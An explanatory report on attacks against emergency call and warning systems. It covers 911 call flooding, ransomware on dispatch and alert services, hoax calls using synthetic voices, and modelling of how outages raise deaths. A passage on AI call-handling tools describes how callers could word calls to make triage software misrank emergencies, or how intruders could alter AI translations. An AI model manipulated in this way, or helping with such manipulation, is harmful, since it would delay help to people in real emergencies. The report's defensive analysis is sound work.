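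## How are emergency communications attacked, and what does AI add?

Attackers have flooded 911 lines with calls, disabled dispatch software, set off a city's sirens at midnight and destroyed a commercial alert service. In most cases, people could still get help because staff had another way to take calls or reach crews. No account of these attacks mentions AI. So far, AI has mostly added deception. Hoax callers have used synthetic voices, and a picture that appears to be AI-generated stopped trains in England.

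### From a phone call to an ambulance

Suppose a man in a small town collapses and his daughter calls 911. Several things have to work before an ambulance arrives:

1. The telephone network has to carry her call to the right centre. A cut cable can stop it, and so can a mass of unwanted calls on the same lines.
2. The centre's equipment has to display her number and location. If it doesn't, she has to give the address herself.
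3. A call taker has to be free to answer and work out what has happened.
4. The computer-aided dispatch software has to record the call and show which ambulance is closest. Without it, staff write the details down and work out whom to send.
5. A dispatcher has to reach the crew, usually by radio, and the crew has to be able to call for more help.

Some centres lost the display of callers' locations during the 2012 derecho, and this can also happen without a storm. On 25 August 2025, a fault in a statewide system in California stopped callers' numbers and locations from reaching dispatchers, so callers had to say where they were, according to Paso Robles Press' *911 service restored in San Luis Obispo County* (2025).

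### From a rising river to a phone alert

A public warning travels in the opposite direction, from officials to residents. Suppose a river is about to flood the same town at night. An official has to learn of the danger, decide who is at risk and write a message. In many places, the official then logs in to online alert software run by a private company. One such service, CodeRED, could send alerts by voice call, text message, email and app, according to Government Technology. It could also pass them to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, the US government's own warning channel. Finally, residents have to notice the message, believe it and leave.

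This chain can fail at any point. The official may act on a false report, an intruder may send a false alert, the software may be down, or residents may ignore a real warning because the last one was false. A missing warning is also harder to notice than an unanswered call like the daughter's, because a sleeping family doesn't know that an alert should have woken them.

### What Next Generation 911 changes

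The older 911 network carries voice calls. Next Generation 911 also accepts texts, pictures, video, and data from medical devices, building alarms and cars, according to *SoS Musings #49*, an article from the security research community CPS-VO. The newer network can also automatically transfer calls from an overloaded centre to another, for example when half a town calls at once.

A centre in another state can answer an emergency call, but the ambulance still has to come from nearby, so local dispatchers remain a bottleneck. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel simulated call flooding against North Carolina's 911 system and found that it could block about 20 per cent of landline callers and half of mobile callers. They also estimated that if centres across the country shared the load, 15 per cent of callers would give up during an attack of one particular size. That rose to 56 per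 cent when they accounted for the need to dispatch help locally. These figures come from a model, so they are better evidence of where the bottleneck is than of how many callers a real attack would block.

The new network also gives attackers more ways in. Grzegorzewski and Holden note that the old copper telephone wires may be the strongest part of the system because nobody can reach them through the internet. Replacing them brings faster service and richer data but removes some of that isolation.

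Grzegorzewski and Holden also warn that intruders could change or delete information in the databases behind the new system. Wrong information may be more dangerous than missing information, because a dispatcher will ask for a missing address but may send an ambulance to a wrong one. The experts CISA consulted also expected that once staff knew some records were corrupt, they would be unable to trust the rest.

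### Five attacks

The table lists the main attacks by what they hit.

| Attack | What failed | How long it lasted | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Texas, August 2024 | 911 phone lines | About seven hours | Backup phone line in one county |
| Baltimore, 2018 | Dispatch software | About 17 hours | Manual dispatch |
| Suisun City, California, August 2026 | City network, including dispatch | More than six weeks | County dispatch centre |
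| Dallas, 2017 | Sirens, which sounded falsely | About an hour and a half, then no sirens | Other alert systems |
| CodeRED, November 2025 | Commercial alert service | Permanent | Broadcasts, websites and alerts sent by the state |

### Blocked phone lines

At around 1 pm on Sunday 4 August 2024, automated calls began flooding the emergency centre in Round Rock, Texas, and normal service didn't return until around 8 pm. KVUE's *Central Texas 911 call lines were 'intentionally' overloaded on Sunday* reports that the disruption spread across several counties. Police in Austin and two nearby cities had trouble hearing callers, didn't receive their locations, or found that other jurisdictions were answering their calls. Some calls in the region didn't get through.

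Hays County lost its normal emergency lines for almost seven hours, but its dispatchers forwarded 911 calls to a backup line and answered them on wireless headsets, according to San Marcos Record's *Regional outage caused 911 issue over weekend*. The county sheriff's office called it a regional outage reported by the phone company AT&T and said it began at about 12:20 pm, some 40 minutes before the flood of calls in Round Rock. The regional council that manages 911 service was clear that someone had overloaded the lines deliberately. The times may differ only because both are approximate, but the difference also shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a fault. Dispatchers in Texas received calls without a location, as did dispatchers in San Luis Obispo County, California, where the cause was an ordinary fault.

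Call flooding doesn't take a large organisation. CPS-VO reports that prosecutors charged an 18-year-old in Arizona with flooding 911 centres in 12 states, using calls from other people's infected phones.

Grzegorzewski and Holden worry about a less obvious kind of attack, in which a hostile state repeatedly adds 30 seconds or a minute to callers' waits. The delay could matter a great deal to someone who has stopped breathing, but an understaffed centre might not recognise it as an attack. Grzegorzewski and Holden expect such delays to erode trust in government over time. They describe this as a possibility and don't report that any state has done it.

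### Disabled dispatch software

In 2018 ransomware hit the server that ran Baltimore's dispatch software. A technician fixing another problem had changed the firewall settings and accidentally left the system exposed, according to McFadden, in *Baltimore*. City officials said they knew of no specific ransom demand. For about 17 hours, staff had to pass on the details of each emergency, including its location, without the software. The city said staff had handled all 911 calls, according to CBS News' *Officials*.

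Suisun City, a small city northeast of San Francisco, was without its own dispatch centre for much longer. Malware infected its computers at about 5:45 am on 7 August 2026, and the city shut down its whole network to contain the malware. Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026) records that the attack affected 911 routing and police and fire dispatch. The city moved its dispatchers to the Solano County dispatch centre, where they were still working on 22 September.

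Reports conflicted at first over whether 911 had stopped working. A city spokesman said dispatchers could answer emergency calls throughout, according to KQED's *Suisun City Declares State of Emergency After Cyberattack*. The mayor later told KQED that the county centre had taken over the calls and the system had never been offline. Both statements fit the city's log if "hit" in the log means that the normal route failed and another replaced it. They don't show whether ambulances and police arrived as quickly as usual.

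Suisun City's disruption lasted more than 60 times as long as Baltimore's but may have been less dangerous per hour, because its dispatchers could work in another centre with working equipment, while Baltimore's had to do without their software. The length of an outage is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also knows what staff used instead.

Several agencies can lose their software at once if they share a supplier or a system. CPS-VO reports that a ransomware attack disrupted a dispatch system shared by Albany, Saratoga and Rensselaer counties in New York State. In November 2026 Vermont took Valcour, a dispatch and records system, offline after its supplier, CrossWind Technologies, warned of a possible security incident. Nearly all of the state's police agencies use Valcour, and it supports many fire and ambulance services, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts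 CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). Dispatchers in one county used paper, radio and phone, which the sheriff said were "just not as efficient". State officials said that 911 calls and emergency responses were unaffected. They had not said whether anyone had broken in, so the shutdown may have been a precaution and not the result of an attack.

### Loss of radio

Vermont's dispatchers could manage without their software partly because they still had radio. An attack that disabled both would leave a centre able to answer calls but slow to pass them on. The experts consulted by CISA thought losing communications lines, including radio, could send responders to the wrong place and endanger them. For example, firefighters in a burning building might not hear an order to leave.

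Mobile phones can replace some of this traffic, but a phone call normally connects two people, while a radio message reaches everyone on the channel. This matters most in a large emergency, when many crews need the same information and the phone network may be overloaded or damaged too.

### False warnings and missing ones

At 11:42 pm on a Friday in 2017, a hacker set off all 156 of Dallas's storm warning sirens. The sirens sounded about 15 times, for 90 seconds each time, before officials turned the system off at 1:17 am. CBS News' *Dallas Emergency Siren System Hacked* reports that the city received about 4,400 911 calls between about 11:30 pm and 3 am, about twice as many as it normally gets between 11 pm and 7 am.

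That is about 1,260 calls an hour, more than four times the usual 275. The comparison is rough, because an ordinary Friday is probably busier at midnight than at 5 am. About 800 calls came in during the busiest 15 minutes, and the longest wait that night was six minutes. The hacker may not have intended to block the emergency line, but anyone with a real emergency had to wait in the same queue as people asking about the sirens.

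Officials could only silence the false warning by shutting down the whole system, which they hoped to have working again by Sunday. If a tornado had come on Saturday, the city would have had to rely on its other alerts.

The ransomware attack on CodeRED disabled an emergency warning system without sending any false alarms. Customers lost access on 10 November 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that a gang called INC Ransom said it had broken in on 1 November and encrypted the files after ransom talks failed. CyberScoop's *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack* reports that dozens of agencies went without the service for about two weeks and that its owner, Crisis24, permanently shut down the old platform. The company had said that more than 10,000 communities used CodeRED.

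The US government's Emergency Alert System, which reaches people through radio and television, kept working, but some local officials also lost their fastest way of using the government's other channels. Muller (2025), who directs emergency management in Beltrami County, Minnesota, reports in *CodeRED Decommissioned* that agencies using CodeRED had their access to the federal warning system revoked. The county could still use its website, Facebook pages and local broadcasters, and it could ask the state to send alerts to mobile phones, though this took longer. It had no way to warn residents by phone call. The failure of one supplier thus weakened two warning methods that were supposed to be independent.

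Crisis24 moved customers to a new platform using a backup from 31 March 2025, so some accounts were missing. Unless the county told everyone to register again, a resident who had signed up over the summer might have expected warnings without learning that they wouldn't come.

### How many outages are attacks?

A 2025 survey by Carbyne, which sells emergency-call technology, found that nearly 90 per cent of US emergency centres had had at least one outage in the past year. The National Emergency Number Association, which represents people who work on 911, helped with the survey. According to StateScoop's *911 systems face increasing outages and cyberattacks, report says*, this figure includes outages from both ageing equipment and cyberattacks, so it doesn't measure how common attacks are. More than half of the centres reported frequent outages from overloaded systems or failed hardware.

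Most centres also said they weren't ready for call flooding, which the survey found was increasing. Carbyne benefits when centres replace their equipment, which is a reason for some caution about the results. Still, the finding that ordinary faults are common is easy to believe.

Simultaneous 911 outages in several states can have ordinary causes, even when they look like a coordinated attack. When 911 failed in parts of Texas, South Dakota, Nebraska and Nevada, the head of the association of state 911 administrators said that someone installing a light pole may have cut a fibre-optic cable. FOX 7 Austin's *911 outages in Texas, other states highlight system vulnerabilities* also reports that tornadoes had disrupted service in Ohio and that Minnesota had a separate network outage.

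### What AI has added so far

Some of the ways in which AI could worsen these attacks have already happened, and others are still forecasts:

| Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Synthetic voices or sounds in hoax calls | Has happened |
| A false image that disrupts a public service | Has happened, if the Lancaster picture was AI-generated |
| Convincing false alerts that appear to come from officials | Forecast |
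| Easier intrusion into emergency centres and their suppliers | Forecast |
| Manipulation of AI tools that handle calls | Forecast |
| AI assistants that take routine calls off staff | Has happened |

### Synthetic voices in hoax calls

Swatting means falsely reporting a serious emergency so that armed police rush to someone's home, school or workplace. The FBI warns that swatting distracts responders from real emergencies and can lead to injuries or deaths. It has also seen the targets shift from private individuals towards schools, government buildings and religious institutions.

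Someone known as Torswats offered such calls for sale on the messaging service Telegram and posted recordings with computer-generated voices. Some of the calls led to lockdowns, searches or an armed response, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 524*. Nobody has identified the software that made the voices, and it may have been an ordinary text-to-speech program of a kind that has existed for decades. The case is therefore better evidence that synthetic voices can fool dispatchers than that recent AI was necessary.

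More recent reports give clearer evidence of AI use. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that hoax callers increasingly use AI to produce remarkably believable voices or sound effects. According to MCAC's *Tennessee student arrested for allegedly making AI-generated bomb threats*, police arrested a student over two voicemail bomb threats that had emptied a school. The voicemails appeared to be AI-generated, but investigators still traced them to the student.

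An honest person can also pass a deception on to the police. In July 2026 a resident of Boone County, Missouri, got a call that displayed their daughter's name and number. A voice that sounded like the daughter's said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded a ransom. Police found the daughter safe and unaware of the call, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*. The scam didn't target the emergency system, but it still drew a coordinated police response. Software that detects synthetic voices in emergency calls wouldn't help in such a case, because the person reporting the crime is real.

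Call centres can't ignore calls just because they sound suspicious. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 1,000 emergency calls is a hoax, and that a detector flags 95 per cent of hoaxes but also 1 per cent of real calls. Out of 100,000 calls, it would flag 95 of the 100 hoaxes and 999 real emergencies. A centre that refused to respond to flagged calls would ignore about ten real emergencies for every hoax it avoided.

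This is why dispatchers follow the rule "when in doubt, send them out", which Contact Center Pipeline's *9-1-1 at Risk* still recommends. The article, written by someone who works for the 911 technology supplier Intrado, suggests telling responders when a call seems doubtful, so that they can arrive prepared for either possibility. A detector could be useful for that even if it was often wrong.

AI might also make call flooding harder to deal with. A call taker can recognise a repeated recording in seconds and hang up. If each false caller had a different voice and could answer questions, the call taker might need minutes to become suspicious, and even then might have to send responders. The same number of calls would take up far more of the staff's time. This is still a forecast, because the Texas reports describe robocalls and don't mention conversations of this kind.

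### A false picture of a broken bridge

In early December 2025 a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture spread on social media that seemed to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains from crossing for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge. This delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

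The British minister Hendy (2025) says in *Railways*, an answer to a question in Parliament, that Network Rail treated the false picture of a broken bridge like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. The normal procedure is to warn or stop trains and send staff to look, while others check cameras, drivers' reports and sensors on the structure. Nobody was hurt and the trains soon ran again. But the procedure also means that a false picture can stop trains even when everyone suspects it is false, because ignoring a report of a bridge that really is broken would be so dangerous.

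How much AI contributed is less certain. Hendy calls the picture AI-generated, while 1News says only that people suspected it was. A skilled person could have made a similar picture with ordinary editing software, but AI makes this faster and possible for people without the skill. Speed matters because the picture was believable only for a short time after the earthquake, before people could see for themselves that the bridge was undamaged.

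One false picture tied up an inspection team for part of a night. After a severe earthquake, inspectors would have real damage to check, and dozens of false pictures could send them to the wrong bridges. Next Generation 911 would let people send such pictures directly to emergency centres. Contact Center Pipeline warns of this danger and expects it to grow, but gives no example.

False official alerts are a similar worry. AI could write one in the right style and in several languages, but writing has rarely been the difficult part, and the Dallas hacker didn't need to write anything. An attacker still has to get into an official system to send a false message through it, and a fake that circulates only on social media has to compete with real announcements from officials.

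### Small agencies and their suppliers

AI could help attackers more with breaking in. The United States has more than 6,000 emergency call centres, which together take about 240 million calls a year. That averages only about 110 calls a day each, so many centres must be small organisations without their own security experts. David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told KQED that attacks on small cities are common because criminals see them as "easy prey".

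In the Baltimore accident, a technician's mistake created a temporary gap, which an attacker had to find before someone closed it. AI agents that can search many networks continuously would probably find more of these gaps before they are closed. AI-assisted intrusion into public bodies has already happened in Mexico and Taiwan, and it is forecast to reach emergency centres and the companies that serve them.

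However, attackers didn't need AI for any of this in 2018, and ransomware gangs already break into small organisations regularly. AI might therefore change how many centres have an outage each year more than it changes the outages themselves. More outages could still be serious. Suisun City could move its dispatchers because the county's centre was still working, but a wave of attacks might hit both.

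### AI in the call centre

Emergency centres have started to use AI themselves. A March 2025 fact sheet from CISA describes an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, that handles up to 40 per cent of calls to the centre's administrative lines, which are separate from the emergency line. Charleston County, South Carolina, has a similar assistant. In New Orleans, AI translates and transcribes calls as they happen, and CISA says this makes accurate processing 70 per cent faster because staff don't have to bring in an interpreter. Other centres use software that detects key words and alerts a supervisor to serious calls.

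AI assistants that answer calls could partly offset the attacks. If half of a centre's calls came in on administrative lines and an assistant handled 40 per cent of those, staff would have a fifth fewer calls to answer. In an incident like the one in Dallas, an assistant might also tell hundreds of callers that the sirens were a false alarm, but only if the centre let it answer the emergency line. In the Carbyne survey, 75 per cent of emergency professionals said they were open to using AI for tasks such as managing surges in calls.

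The same tools also give attackers a new target. CISA warns that attackers may target AI systems with design weaknesses, and that an outside company may process the data. A caller might, for example, choose words that make the software rank a false emergency above a real one. Someone who broke into the outside company's systems might alter translations, and a call taker who doesn't speak the caller's language might be unable to tell. CISA presents such manipulation as a risk and reports no case of it.

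The damage an error or attack could do depends on what the tool decides. An assistant that only takes reports of lost property can waste a resident's time, but a tool that decides which emergency call a person hears first could delay an ambulance. The examples in CISA's fact sheet are mostly of the safer kind, in which AI supports staff or answers administrative lines. A centre could still come to depend on such an assistant if it cut jobs because the assistant was taking routine calls. If the assistant then failed, a smaller team would have to handle those calls.

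## Why does losing emergency communications make a crisis deadlier?

Losing emergency communications makes a crisis deadlier because help comes later, crews go to the wrong place, warnings reach people too late, and people stop trusting official messages. Of these, only the effect of delayed help has been measured well. In studies of cardiac arrest, each extra minute before help arrives lowers the odds of survival by roughly 7 to 11 per cent. But few outages have a confirmed death toll, partly because many callers find another way to get help and partly because it is hard to prove that a late ambulance caused a death.

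### Help comes later

The harm from delay is clearest in cardiac arrest, because a brain without blood flow suffers damage within minutes. In *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, Goto, Funada and Goto (2018) analysed 553,426 cardiac arrests that happened outside hospitals in Japan between 2010 and 2014. After they adjusted for other differences between patients, each extra minute of ambulance response time lowered the odds of being alive with good brain function a month later by 11%. Compounded over six extra minutes, that would roughly halve the odds (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5).

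A smaller study in Taipei, *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found a similar effect among 4,278 patients. Each extra minute before a crew able to give advanced treatment arrived reduced the chance of leaving hospital alive by 7 per cent and of a good neurological outcome by 9 per cent. The researchers left out patients who waited 15 minutes or more, so the result doesn't cover the long delays likely in a disaster.

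Neither study was an experiment. For example, ambulances take longer to reach remote homes, and the people who live there may differ in ways the records don't capture. Marathons allow a fairer comparison, because nobody chooses the day of their heart attack. *The pandemic revealed the health risks of hospital ransomware attacks* (2021) describes a study of US marathons which found that people who had heart attacks while a race was under way were more likely to die within a month than people who had them on other days. Closed roads probably delayed their care.

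### Why waits grow so fast in a surge

During a storm, callers can wait a long time even when a call centre has enough staff, on average, to answer everyone, because calls arrive in bursts. Call takers who are free half the time can absorb a burst, but when they are nearly always busy, each burst leaves a queue that they have little spare time to clear.

Queueing theory gives a standard formula for this:

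Average wait = chance that every call taker is busy × average call length ÷ (number of call takers × share of capacity unused)

Suppose a county has ten call takers and an average call lasts two minutes, so the centre can handle at most 300 calls an hour. As a windstorm arrives and the number of calls rises, the average wait changes like this:

| Calls per hour | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
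| 150 | 50% | 1 second |
| 240 | 80% | 25 seconds |
| 270 | 90% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 285 | 95% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 297 | 99% | 19 minutes |

From the first row to the fourth, the number of calls less than doubles, but the wait becomes about 200 times as long. A caller reporting a cardiac arrest waits behind one reporting a fallen branch, because nobody knows what a call is about until someone answers it.

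These are long-run averages, and a 19-minute wait would take hours to build up. The formula also assumes that calls arrive independently and that nobody hangs up. In a real storm, many people call about the same fallen tree at once, which makes the queue worse, while others give up, which shortens the queue but leaves their calls unanswered. If calls exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing. At 360 calls an hour, this centre would fall behind by one caller every minute.

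If an attack disabled the centre's dispatch software and staff had to write everything down, each call might last 2.4 minutes instead of two. The effect on waiting times would depend on how busy the centre was. On a quiet day, with 150 calls an hour, the average wait would rise from one second to about four, which hardly anyone would notice. In a storm, with 240 calls an hour, it would rise from 25 seconds to more than five minutes, a dangerous delay.

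Backup systems can also be overloaded. On 25 June 2023 a fault disrupted the UK's 999 emergency service, which the telecoms company BT operates. BT eventually moved the calls to its backup platform, but the platform "struggled with demand", according to *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom found that the platform was too small for demand that BT could reasonably have expected.

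### Help goes to the wrong place

Sending an ambulance to the wrong address delays help for the patient and, in a disaster, probably for someone else who is waiting. Suppose the ambulance drives eight minutes to the wrong street, spends four minutes looking for the patient and takes ten more to reach the right street. The patient waits 22 minutes instead of perhaps eight, and the crew loses 14 minutes it could have spent helping someone else.

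Communications failures can also mislead officials about which areas need help. A call that never connects may leave no record at the emergency centre, so a district where the phones have failed can look calmer than one with constant calls. Commanders who send crews where the calls come from would then miss the people who are worst off.

On 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus stopped connecting many calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number. According to the *Opening Statement* of DITRDCSA, the federal department responsible for communications, Optus reported a problem at 2:45 pm. Seven minutes later, it said it had fixed the fault and that up to ten calls might have been affected. The real number was more than 450. The department learned how serious the outage was at about 3:30 pm the next day, too late to send help to anyone whose call had failed.

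When crews go to the wrong place, the people waiting for them face the same risks from delay as anyone else who waits for help. How often this happens is unknown, and nobody seems to have measured how many people die as a result.

### Warnings come too late

A warning can prevent injuries that ambulance crews could only treat afterward. Losing warnings can therefore do more damage than losing the emergency line, especially in a fire or flood that crews can't enter.

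The harm from a delayed warning depends on how much time people need to act on it. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (Shaik, Demil and Oussalah, 2025) describes a warning system as a link between the authority that raises the alarm and the people in danger, who need information they can act on. In a hypothetical valley, a flood will arrive in an hour and households need between 20 and 50 minutes to leave, spread evenly across that range. If the warning goes out ten minutes late, everyone can still escape. If it is 25 minutes late, half of the households can't leave in time, and if it is 40 minutes late, almost none can.

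Delay does no harm in the first ten minutes, then nearly all of its harm in the next thirty. An outage of the alert system matters less before a hurricane, which forecasters can usually predict days ahead, than before a flash flood or a fast wildfire. In those cases, an attacker might need to disrupt the system for only a few minutes.

Deaths from a missing warning are harder to count than deaths after a failed call. A phone company can list the callers who didn't get through, but nobody can identify the people who would have left home only if they had received an alert, because some would have stayed anyway and others saw the smoke and left without being told.

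### People stop trusting official messages

A false alarm can do its worst damage later, by making people less likely to obey a real warning. If 80 per cent of a town's 10,000 residents would normally obey an order to leave, and a false alert last month lowered that to 60 per cent, another 2,000 people would stay behind. These numbers are invented, but the experts CISA consulted expected an effect of this kind. The loss of trust would also outlast the attack, because repairing the sirens doesn't restore people's belief in them.

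People can also lose trust in the emergency line. During the Optus outage, many callers heard only silence. Next time, they may drive to hospital instead of calling, even when the line works and an ambulance would be faster. People who doubt the line may also make test calls, which add to operators' work. Brown reports in *Telstra outage* that an opposition politician was criticised for making test calls to Triple Zero during another Australian outage in July 2026. One person's test calls do little harm, but thousands of people testing the line would join the same queue as the injured.

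The evidence for lasting distrust is mostly indirect. In 2017 Hurricane Maria left Puerto Rico without power for months, and researchers later interviewed ten health care providers and ten administrators there for *The impact of Hurricane Maria on Puerto Rico's health system*. The interviewees described feeling abandoned by the government and mistrusting it. Their accounts show that a failed response can damage trust, but not how many people would ignore the next warning.

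### Why the harm multiplies

A simple formula brings the effects of delay together:

Extra deaths = urgent cases × added risk per minute × minutes of delay

Suppose that each minute of delay raises an urgent patient's risk of death by one percentage point. The other numbers are also invented:

| Situation | Urgent cases | Delay | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage alone | 50 | 6 minutes | 3 |
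| Disaster alone | 500 | 2 minutes | 10 |
| Both together | 500 | 8 minutes | 40 |

On an ordinary day, the outage delays help by six minutes for 50 people, and three of them die as a result. During the disaster, the same delay affects 500 people and causes 30 deaths. The disaster itself kills 10 people, so the total is 40 deaths, compared with 13 if the outage and the disaster had done separate harm. The word "multiplier" refers to the 27 additional deaths, which occur because ten times as many people depend on the disabled system, even though the outage is no worse than before.

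The disaster may also kill people whom no ambulance could have saved. If 200 people died at once when the storm hit, the outage would quadruple the deaths from delay but raise the total toll by only about 14 per cent, from 210 to 240. A failure of public warnings could increase the share of deaths caused by delay, because it raises the number of urgent cases. If a late alert doubled that number to 1,000 and the delay stayed at eight minutes, the formula would give 80 extra deaths, not counting anyone killed outright.

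### Does the example survive more realistic assumptions?

Losing one percentage point of survival per minute of delay is about right for cardiac arrest. The odds ratio that Goto and colleagues found implies that the first minute of delay lowers a 10 per cent chance of survival by one point. But many urgent callers have a broken hip or a treatable infection, and a few minutes probably matter much less to them. If the average loss were a tenth of a point per minute, the three results would be 0.3, 1 and 4 deaths. There would be far fewer deaths, but the two events together would still cause about three times as many as they would separately.

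The risk per minute is also unlikely to stay constant. *Timing is survival*, a Norwegian modelling study of earlier emergency calls, uses a curve in which each minute removes the same share of whatever chance is left:

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − r)^(t − t₀)

Here S₀ is the chance of survival at the usual response time t₀, and r is the share of the remaining chance lost with each further minute. If urgent patients start with a 10 per cent chance of survival and lose a tenth of what remains each minute, the outage alone causes 2.3 deaths, the disaster alone 9.5 and both together 28.5. The combined toll exceeds the sum of the separate tolls by about 17 deaths, down from 27, because each further minute of delay reduces survival by less than the one before.

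This curve shouldn't be extrapolated too far either. In the Norwegian model, calling ten minutes earlier in Bergen raises survival from 47.7 to 98.5 per cent, which is hard to believe for cardiac arrest. Survival also levels off in data on cardiac arrests caused by injury. In *Association between emergency medical service transport time and survival*, patients whose hearts were still not beating on arrival at hospital had an estimated survival of 6 per cent with the shortest journeys and 1 per cent after 15 minutes. Longer journeys made little further difference because survival was already close to zero. An outage that lasts all day may therefore harm a particular patient no more than one that lasts half an hour, although new patients keep needing help throughout.

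The example also adds the two delays, although they might overlap. If every ambulance is already busy, a patient who waits six minutes on the phone may lose less than six minutes, because no crew was free to come. The multiplier would disappear completely only if the combined delay were 2.6 minutes instead of eight. The queueing example suggests that eight minutes could equally be an underestimate, because a fault that adds seconds on a quiet day can add minutes during a surge.

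The most important assumption may be that the outage delays everyone. If three-quarters of callers got through by another route without losing time, the outage and disaster together would cause 17.5 deaths instead of 40. The multiplier would remain, but most of its harm would be gone. The number of deaths an outage causes therefore depends heavily on how well the alternatives work, which varied widely in three recent failures.

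### Three emergency lines that failed

All three failures were accidents, and none coincided with a disaster.

| Outage | Calls that failed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UK 999 service, June 2023 | Nearly 14,000 attempts by 12,392 callers | No serious harm confirmed |
| Optus, Australia, September 2025 | 455 of 605 | Police linked two |
| Telstra, Australia, July 2026 | 611, while 59,321 connected | None reported |

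The Optus outage began with a faulty firewall upgrade and lasted almost 14 hours. It affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. AAP reports that Optus and its contractor Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem, although five people had already told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls weren't working.

Early reports linked the outage to three deaths, then to a fourth. One of the four was an eight-week-old boy in South Australia. *Optus' Triple Zero failure "unlikely" to have contributed to baby's death* (iTnews) reports that his grandmother's call failed but she immediately got through on another phone in the house, and police concluded that the outage was unlikely to have contributed to his death. *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* (Information Age) reports that by December 2025 police had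 told Optus that only two deaths were linked to the outage. The figure was still two in July 2026.

Hampton's *Optus outage* mentions a 68-year-old woman who died at home after her husband couldn't reach emergency services. To show that an outage caused a death like this, investigators have to establish that a call failed, that help came later as a result, and that earlier help would probably have saved the patient. Phone records can settle whether the call failed, but doctors have to judge whether earlier help would have saved the patient, and for many conditions they can only estimate a probability.

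The court case against Optus also won't settle whether failed emergency calls caused any deaths. ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, alleges that the company breached two legal duties on 1,005 occasions by failing to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls. The regulator can prove those breaches without showing that anyone died because of them.

Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, had an outage on 8 July 2026 after a server that synchronises the network's clocks restarted with the wrong date. About 1 per cent of Triple Zero calls failed. Telstra started a welfare check for each of the 611 failures, and police followed up 144 cases without reporting any harm. Vicki Brady, who runs Telstra, also told senators in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady* that rival networks had carried about 3,200 more emergency calls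 from Telstra customers than usual. She has reason to present the outage favourably, but the communications minister also said that police had found no adverse outcomes.

Early reports can overstate the number of deaths caused by an outage. A senator claimed that a woman died because calls to Triple Zero failed, but police found that a neighbour's emergency call had connected. Some later calls failed, when the woman was already in hospital or on her way there, and police thought this might have caused the misunderstanding.

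Death tolls from outages can also be too low. The UK's 999 service was disrupted for ten and a half hours, including about an hour when nobody could reach an operator, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023). If people whose calls failed had died at the same rate as in the Optus outage, about two for every 455 failed calls, more than 50 would have died. The emergency authorities confirmed no cases of serious harm. Most British callers could probably get through by trying again, since only some calls failed for most of the day, whereas three-quarters of calls failed on the affected part of the Optus network.

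The failed calls may still have caused deaths that no one confirmed. Suppose that 600 of the British callers had urgent problems and waited an average of three minutes longer. If each minute of delay raised the risk of death by one percentage point, about 18 more people would die. If it raised the risk by a tenth of a point, about two would. Neither figure would stand out in national statistics, because roughly 1,800 people die in the UK on an average day and the number varies by dozens from day to day. Finding these deaths would require examining each case, and the doctors treating a patient might not know that the first call for help had failed.

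### Deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware

The best statistical evidence that a cyberattack can kill comes from hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to the records of patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Patients already in hospital when an attack began were 34 to 38 per cent more likely to die there than they would otherwise have been, or about 13 or 14 additional deaths per 1,000 such patients.

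The researchers couldn't simply compare these patients with people who had gone home before the attack. Anyone still in hospital on a given day tends to be sicker than someone who has already left. They therefore measured the same difference at hospitals that hadn't been attacked and subtracted it:

Effect = (deaths among patients present − deaths among earlier patients) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at other hospitals

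This comparison works if the attack's timing was unrelated to how sick the patients were. The researchers found that admissions, revenue and death rates didn't predict when an attack would come. The result also held when they compared attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later. Patients admitted before the attack also couldn't have chosen their hospital because of it.

The headline estimate is uncertain. With the main comparison group, the increase was 1.27 percentage points, on an average death rate of 3.7 per cent. The margin of error is about 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the true relative increase could be from about 11 to 57 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, covering 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found a rise of only 0.77 points with that kind of comparison, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent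 of the time.

The earlier version also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This may be because the attacks killed some patients who would have died soon anyway. Or the attacks may have slowed discharges, so that some people died in hospital instead of at home a few days later. In that case, hospital deaths would overstate the lives lost. The increase was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks that disrupted care most, as one would expect if disruption was the cause.

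A hospital that loses its computers has some of the same problems as a dispatch centre that loses its communications. Staff at attacked hospitals told reporters that they couldn't see patients' histories or scans. McGlave and colleagues found that ambulances brought 26 per cent fewer patients to the emergency room in the first week of an attack. During a 2022 attack, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could look after.

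Nearby hospitals took in almost all of the displaced emergency patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths there. For hospitals in the same region, the margin of error rules out an increase as large as the one at the attacked hospitals. This is evidence that a health system can absorb a local failure, but it comes mostly from ordinary weeks, when nearby hospitals had room. An earthquake that filled every hospital in the region would leave displaced patients with fewer places to go, and the study can't show what would happen to them.

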